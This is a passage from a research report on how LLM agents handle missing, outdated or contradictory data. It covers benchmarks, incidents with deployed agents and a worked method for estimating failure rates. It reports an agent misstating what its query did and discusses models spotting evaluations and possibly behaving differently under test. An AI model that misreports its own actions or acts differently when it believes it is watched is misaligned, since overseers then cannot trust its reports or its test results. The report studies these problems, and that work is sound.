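Testers can also start from mistakes that agents have already made. For *MIRAGE-Bench*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025) searched existing benchmarks for situations where agents repeatedly went wrong. They saved the history up to just before the mistake and asked models for the next action, so every model faced the same decision.

In one case, an agent has to send two colleagues their passwords. It tries to open a chat with Mark, but the screen still shows the chat with Mike. The agent assumes the switch worked and sends Mark's password to Mike. The agent's own failed click created the mismatch, so nobody had to invent a false record.

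These situations still come from benchmarks, not deployment. They were also chosen because some agent failed in them, so agents will fail more often on them than on ordinary steps. A company could use the same method on its own incidents, with a copy of each frozen history in which the defect is corrected as a control.

### Larger data and newer models

Agents in ToxicBench seldom made a fresh check when a total was wrong, even though the tables were tiny and quick to check. They seem unlikely to check more often when checking takes longer. However, real companies have other ways to catch errors, such as a published monthly total, which small test environments may lack.

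The Data Agent Benchmark tests agents on more material. One of its datasets spreads stock prices over 2,754 tables, and all three current agents answered at least 80% of the questions about it correctly. Another contains 95 megabytes of text about software vulnerabilities, and the best score was 18%. Size alone evidently doesn't make a dataset hard. Untidy text, which an agent has to interpret before it can compare anything, may matter more.

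The age of the models is a more serious problem for exact percentages. Kaynar and colleagues and Kraishan tested mostly small or superseded models, so their rates are weak evidence about the best agents at the end of 2026. In Zhao and colleagues' study of duplicate records, the newest models did much better than earlier ones when the search reported two matches, but no better when it returned only the first. Better models seem to make better use of signs of a defect, but only if the tool's output includes those signs.

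### Can a model tell that a defect is a test?

Models can often distinguish tests from real use when asked. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts from both sources. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached an AUC of 0.83, meaning that, given one test and one real case, it would rate the test as more likely to be a test 83% of the time. People reached 0.92, and both did better on agent transcripts than on chats. Newer models have since replaced the ones studied, and a correct answer when asked doesn't show that a model makes this distinction while working or acts differently as a result.

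Nobody appears to have measured whether results from planted data defects hold in real use. An agent that suspects it is being tested may check more carefully than it would in real use, in which case the test will overstate its vigilance. It may also take less care because it believes no real customer can lose money.

A paired design removes part of the problem. If the simulated shop looks artificial, it looks equally artificial in the clean run, so any suspicion this raises affects both results. Pairing doesn't help if the defect itself makes the model suspect a test. To check for this, a tester could stop both runs just after the return that differs between them and ask the model how likely it is that this is a test. If the model gives a higher estimate in the degraded run, the tester should repeat the comparison with natural defects from logs, because an odd record may look like a test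 even when nobody planted it.

### What incidents in deployed systems can show

*Where LLM Agents Get Stuck Debugging Databases* (Pinto, 2026) follows Claude Code through eight database incidents over ten days at a large technology company. In all five incidents that depended on several processes using the database at the same time, the agent first settled on a wrong explanation, and most of these mistakes led to fixes that the team later had to correct.

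The agent often lacked the evidence it needed. Some failures involved a lock, which makes one process wait while another changes a record. The agent couldn't query the production database, so a person had to run each query, and by then the lock might be gone. In one incident, the agent went through six wrong explanations before measurements led to a configuration change.

Pinto concludes that access was a bigger limit than reasoning. All five incidents involved an access gap, but four also involved a reasoning error. Pinto directed the agent, selected the evidence and labelled the mistakes himself, and no second agent with full access worked on the same incidents. He says the wrong explanations were not fabrications, but he uses that word only for claims that contradict evidence the agent has already seen. This report uses it more broadly, so an explanation that merely fits the evidence can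 still be a fabrication if the agent states it as fact.

Amazon says that, in an incident at its online shop, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. It maintains that the cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems let the engineer's error spread further than it should have. Fortune (2026), citing the Financial Times, reports that an internal document originally listed AI-assisted changes as a factor in a series of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference to AI before a meeting about them.

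Even by Amazon's account, outdated text led to bad advice, which contributed to an outage. But Amazon didn't say whether the page was dated, whether the tool flagged any uncertainty, or how often the tool gives good advice from the same wiki. An engineer who read the page without the tool might have made the same mistake. Reports like these show that a kind of failure happens in real use, but not how often, because nobody reports the cases that went well.

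Larger collections of failures have a similar problem. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (Li, Bahsoon and Chen, 2026) compares 397 failures described in research papers with 1,196 from GitHub, a site where developers share code and report bugs. The papers emphasised planning, reasoning and knowledge, while the GitHub reports were mostly about tools, interfaces and infrastructure. Li and colleagues warn that this comparison doesn't show how common each failure is. A developer will probably report a tool that crashes, but can't report a wrong total that nobody has noticed.

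### Estimating the share of each defect from logs

A company that runs an agent can estimate these shares itself by drawing a random sample of cases and having people compare what the agent read with the best available evidence of what was true at the time. For the refund agent, that evidence would include the warehouse's scans, the carrier's records and the change history of the shop's database. The company shouldn't rely on error messages or complaints, because silent faults produce few of either.

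Reviewers have to look at the agent's calls as well as its explanations. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that claims to have excluded trial accounts when its query included them. A problem noted in the log may also not have been fixed. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in the runs it examined, something flagged a deviation 31% of the time, but no response removed it. It also reports that 45% of the failures in one set of recordings ended with a crash, after which the harness produced a final answer that no agent had written.

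Suppose that the shop reviews 400 random refund requests and tests its agent on each kind of defect. All the numbers here are invented.

| Context | Cases in the sample | Share | Success in the test | Expected failures per 10,000 requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 340 | 85% | 95% | 425 |
| Missing | 28 | 7% | 70% | 210 |
| Contradictory | 12 | 3% | 50% | 150 |
| Misidentified | 4 | 1% | 30% | 70 |
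| Outdated | 16 | 4% | 40% | 240 |

With the formula for success across conditions, the expected overall rate is

0.85 × 95% + 0.07 × 70% + 0.03 × 50% + 0.01 × 30% + 0.04 × 40% = 89%.

Neither the 95% from the clean test alone nor the 57% from a plain average of the five conditions is a good forecast. The table also shows where repairs would help most. Outdated records are less common than missing facts but cause more failures. If a refund to the wrong person costs ten times as much as any other failure, misidentification becomes the most expensive problem, even though it affects only 1% of requests.

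Random sampling matters because a degraded case may show no sign of a problem. Suppose that 40 of the 400 cases contain an error message or a remark by the agent that something is wrong, and that 24 of these are degraded. Suppose also that 36 of the other 360 cases are degraded. A team that reviewed only those 40 cases would miss 36 of the 60 degraded cases.

The estimates for rare defects are uncertain. Four misidentified records in 400 are consistent with a true share of about 0.3% to 2.5%, and a defect that never appears in the sample could still affect 0.7% of requests. The overall forecast is less sensitive to this uncertainty. If the test results were exact, sampling error in the shares would give the 89% forecast a standard error of about 0.8 points. Error in the clean success rate matters more because that rate has so much weight in the forecast. If the rate comes from 100 independent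 runs, it adds a standard error of 1.9 points, so the team shouldn't save money by running the clean task only a few times.

The team should also split each category by whether the agent could have found the truth, because the correct behaviour and the success rate both depend on that. It has to update the shares when its databases or tools change, and rerun the tests when the model or harness changes.

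The team can use the same sample to check directly whether planted defects predict real performance. Based on the test, the agent should handle about 6 of the 16 outdated cases correctly. If reviewers find it handled 14, the planted defects were probably harder than the natural ones, and the team should use the real cases to make better tests. Sixteen cases can reveal only a large mismatch, since a predicted rate of 40% has a standard error of 12 points. A company with thousands of reviewed cases could measure the difference much more precisely, but none of the studies described here makes this comparison.
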